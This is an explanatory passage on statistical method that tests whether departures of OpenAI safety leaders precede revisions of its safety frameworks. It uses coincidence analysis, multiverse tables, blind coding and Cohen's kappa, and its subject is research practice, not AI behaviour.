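Writers who see a pattern usually quote the share in step 3. The share in step 4 comes from the same two matches, and it shows that eight of the ten departures had no framework change in the next 90 days.

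For step 5, Donges and colleagues use the actual number of events instead of an annual rate. With a window of W days, a period of T days and N departures, the chance that a given framework change has at least one departure before it is:

1 − (1 − W / T)^N = 1 − (1 − 90 / 974)^10 = 62%

If each of the three framework changes has a 62% chance of a match, the chance of two or more matches is about 68%. OpenAI's result is therefore what one would expect if departures and framework changes were unrelated. Drafting time can justify the choice of lag. OpenAI was working on version 2 at least 67 days before publishing it, so a departure during those 67 days cannot have prompted the work. With a 67-day lag and a 90-day window, Candela no longer counts for version 2, but Lilian Weng, who left at some point in November 2024, probably does.

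Donges and colleagues tested the method on 3,468 floods and 1,152 epidemics between 1950 and 2009, matching events only within the same country. About 20% of the epidemics followed a flood within a month, and more than 50% followed one within a year. The share can only rise as the window gets longer, so a high share over a long window is weak evidence of a link on its own. Matches were more frequent than chance would explain for windows of up to three months and of 9 to 13 months, but not for windows in between.

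The flood study also warns that floods and epidemics can coincide without being related, because both cluster in the rainy season. The launch of a major AI model may have a similar effect, since a company might revise its framework and reorganise its staff around the same launch. Donges and colleagues suggest shuffling the observed gaps between events as a better comparison when events cluster, but this requires many events, and even their own data had too few.

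*CoinCalc* (2016) describes free software for these calculations. The method uses only the dates of events, so the departure of a framework's co-author counts the same as the departure of someone who had no involvement with it.

### What so few revisions can show

OpenAI has published one revision of its Preparedness Framework, so the test can only give the probability of one match occurring by chance, such as 39% or 77%. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. With two departures a year, a single match would meet that threshold only if the window were nine days or shorter.

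More revisions would help, but a broad rule and a long window increase the number needed. If the chance of a match is 39%, four revisions in a row must each follow a departure to pass the 5% test. At 77%, the number rises to twelve, and at 95% it rises to 57, far more versions of a safety framework than any AI company has published.

Anthropic's eight revisions look more promising, but they came 128 days apart on average, and the simple calculation works only when the window is much shorter than that. For a 90-day window, an analyst would have to place the departures at random thousands of times and count the matches each time. The analyst could also pool companies, as long as a departure from OpenAI counts only towards OpenAI's framework changes. Pooling would give more cases but mix companies that revise their rules at very different rates.

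A non-significant result is also weak evidence. Even if one departure had led OpenAI to change its framework, a test on three framework changes would almost certainly miss it.

### The freedom to choose rules afterwards

These calculations assume that the list-maker chose the rules without looking at the dates. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that making such choices after seeing the data can produce false results. The researchers had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. The students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth, a statistically significant difference. The researchers used ordinary methods and reported them truthfully. They reached the impossible result that hearing a song made people younger by using the freedom researchers normally have over what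 to measure, when to stop collecting data and what to report.

Simmons and colleagues then used 15,000 sets of random numbers to measure the effect of this freedom. Without it, a test should find a false effect in 5% of the sets. Being able to choose among two outcome measures and their average raised the rate to 9.5%. Four such freedoms together raised it to 60.7%.

This can happen even when a researcher runs only one test, as Gelman and Loken (2013) point out in *The garden of forking paths*, because the researcher would have run a different test if the data had looked different. A writer who sees that Candela changed jobs three weeks before version 2 will find a 30-day window natural, but would have found 90 days just as natural if Candela had moved ten weeks before. The writer has done nothing dishonest, but the figure for chance matches within 30 days is too low, because the writer would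 also have accepted a match at 70 days.

### Running every defensible combination

One remedy is to run the analysis with every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results, which Steegen et al. (2016) call a multiverse analysis. They applied it to the claim that women's religiosity depended on where they were in their menstrual cycle and whether they were single. The original study of 275 women found a significant effect. Steegen et al. listed the reasonable options for five decisions about the data, which gave 120 combinations, and only seven of these produced a significant result.

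A second study held up better, with 88 significant results out of 210. Much of the variation came from one questionnaire answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. A multiverse analysis can therefore show which decision needs a better definition. In a guide to the method, Short et al. (2026) observe that researchers can often defend such choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them. The same is true of the choice between a 30-day and a 90-day window.

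The next table does this for OpenAI's three framework changes. The narrow rule covers the ten people above. The broad rule adds six departures that the press treated as safety news, those of Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Ryan Beiermeister, Sandhini Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar, and Achiam's later resignation. That makes sixteen in 974 days, or six a year. The last column gives the approximate chance of at least as many matches if the departures were timed at random.

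| Leader rule | Date used | Window | Framework changes with a departure before them | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Effective | 30 days | 2 of 3 | 18% |
| Narrow | Effective | 90 days | 2 of 3 | 68% |
| Narrow | Announcement | 30 days | 1 of 3 | 61% |
| Narrow | Announcement | 90 days | 2 of 3 | 68% |
| Broad | Effective | 30 days | 2 of 3 | 34% |
| Broad | Effective | 90 days | 2 of 3 | 88% |
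| Broad | Announcement | 30 days | 2 of 3 | 34% |
| Broad | Announcement | 90 days | 2 of 3 | 88% |

The same count in seven of the eight combinations could make the finding look more solid than it is. The chance of getting that count at random ranges from 18% to 88%, and no row comes near 5%. Reporting only "two of three" omits these chance figures, which vary more than the count does. A fuller broad list would include more of the researchers who left in 2024, which would raise the chance figures further.

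The odd row depends on how Heidecke's exit is dated. It became public 39 days before OpenAI announced the rewrite, but he left at the end of July, about 18 days before the announcement. If "the end of July" meant any date before July 19, the first row would also fall to one of three.

The table leaves out Dylan Scandinaro's move from Preparedness because OpenAI disputes part of the account. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered the reported break-up on 17 August, a day before OpenAI announced the rewrite. If Scandinaro's move were included by announcement date, the one row that differs would rise to two of three, matching the others.

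No departure falls in the window before the Frontier Governance Framework under any combination. The nearest event is Achiam's loss of his team, reported 106 days earlier. With a 120-day window and announcement dates, all three of OpenAI's framework changes came within four months of losing a safety leader, but even under the narrow rule this would happen by chance roughly 40% of the time.

The result also depends on which revisions are counted. Counting only published revisions of the Preparedness Framework leaves only version 2, which has a match in all eight rows, and a writer could report that as 100%. At the other extreme, a coder could count an update to the Frontier Governance Framework in which OpenAI replaced one reference with another. ConductAtlas (2026), a log of changes to company policies, recorded that update on 21 July 2026. Counting it would add another match, because the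 news about Heidecke had come out 11 days before.

A multiverse should contain only options that someone could seriously defend. A two-year window, for example, would add rows but no information. Deciding which options are reasonable is a judgement, as Steegen et al. accept, but readers can see the options and argue about them.

### Fixing the rules and hiding the dates

Before comparing any dates, a list-maker should publish a dated codebook that sets out the leader rule, the window, the lag and which documents count. Choosing these rules without knowing the dates is hard for past events, because anyone interested in the subject already knows roughly when they happened. It is still possible for OpenAI's unpublished rewrite, because someone who sets the rules now cannot fit them to its publication date.

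The people who code leadership changes should not see the framework dates. A coder who knows that version 2 came out on 15 April 2025 might prefer whichever date for Candela makes the clearer sequence. One person can collect the sources and black out every mention of a framework, and another can then do the coding. Obsolete's article on Candela discusses version 2 at length, so a coder could still guess what was blacked out, and anyone who follows AI closely may remember the dates. A coder from outside the field would be less likely to know them, but would need a codebook that explains what each role involves.

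The list-maker should log each correction with the old entry, the new one, the source, the date of the change and whether they had already compared the two sets of dates. For example, a coder who recorded the end of OpenAI's Preparedness team on 17 August 2026 would have had to change the entry after the company denied it the next day. The log lets readers check whether corrections made after the comparison mostly favoured one conclusion.

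Fixed rules and hidden dates stop a list-maker from choosing the rules to suit the result, but, as Steegen et al. stress, these safeguards do not make an arbitrary choice less arbitrary. A 90-day window chosen in advance still gives the result for only 90 days, so the list-maker should also publish the results for the other combinations.

### Measuring agreement between two coders

Two people should code the same candidates independently, because a rule that seems clear to its author may not be clear to anyone else. For example, two coders might each decide whether 20 invented candidates count as safety leaders.

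| | Second coder includes | Second coder excludes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder includes | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| First coder excludes | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 14 of the 20, or 70%. Some of that agreement would occur even if both were guessing. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* gives an example in which two observers agree on 68% of cases, exactly the rate expected by chance.

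Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It imagines that each coder keeps the same share of inclusions but hands them out at random, a model that *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* calls "always guess". The first coder includes 60% of the candidates and the second includes 50%:

chance agreement = (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.5

kappa = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.40

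So the coders achieved 40% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses a common scale that puts 0.40 at the top of the "fair" band, though it describes the scale's categories as arbitrary. Many researchers look for 0.6 or more.

A kappa of 0.40 would be too low for a main list, because the coders disagree on six of the 20 candidates and a claimed sequence may depend on a single candidate. The first coder included two more people than the second, which suggests the first read the rule more loosely. They should discuss the six cases, rewrite the rule and test it on new candidates, because agreement on the same 20 could come from remembering the discussion.

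With so few candidates, the figure is also imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% range from about 0 to 0.8.

Kappa also depends on who is on the candidate list. Adding 20 salespeople whom both coders correctly exclude raises agreement to 85% and kappa to 0.625, above the usual target, even though the coders are no better at the difficult cases. A list-maker should therefore publish the full table of agreements and disagreements and explain how the candidates were chosen. Even a high kappa shows only that the coders read the rule in the same way, and both could still be wrong if they trusted the same mistaken headline.

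Kappa in this form treats a one-day disagreement about a date the same as a 100-day one, so for dates the coders should report how many days apart their entries were.

### What fixed rules leave out

Someone who knows OpenAI well could object that this method ignores the most useful evidence. Every row of the OpenAI table counts Candela's move as a match for version 2, though an informed reader would discount that match because OpenAI had already started the revision when he moved. The rules also treat a head of safety who could propose changes to a framework the same as one who had no say in it.

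The objection is correct when the aim is to explain a single case. Knowing who wrote the first draft of version 2 would help more than any calculation based on three dates. Gelman and Loken also consider it reasonable for scientists to refine their ideas after seeing the data.

When someone uses context to decide which cases to count, their knowledge of what happened after each departure can bias the choice. A critic of OpenAI will find reasons to keep Heidecke and drop the departures that had no revision after them, and a defender will find reasons to do the opposite, even if both know the company well.

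Some of this knowledge can go into the rules in advance. A codebook can set a lag based on drafting time, or exclude anyone who helped write the new text, provided that the coder checks every departure for such evidence, not only the inconvenient ones. Evidence found later can go in a notes column, with a second count that reflects it beside the first. Without Candela, the narrow rule with effective dates would find one match in three instead of two, and readers could decide whether to accept the reason for leaving him out.
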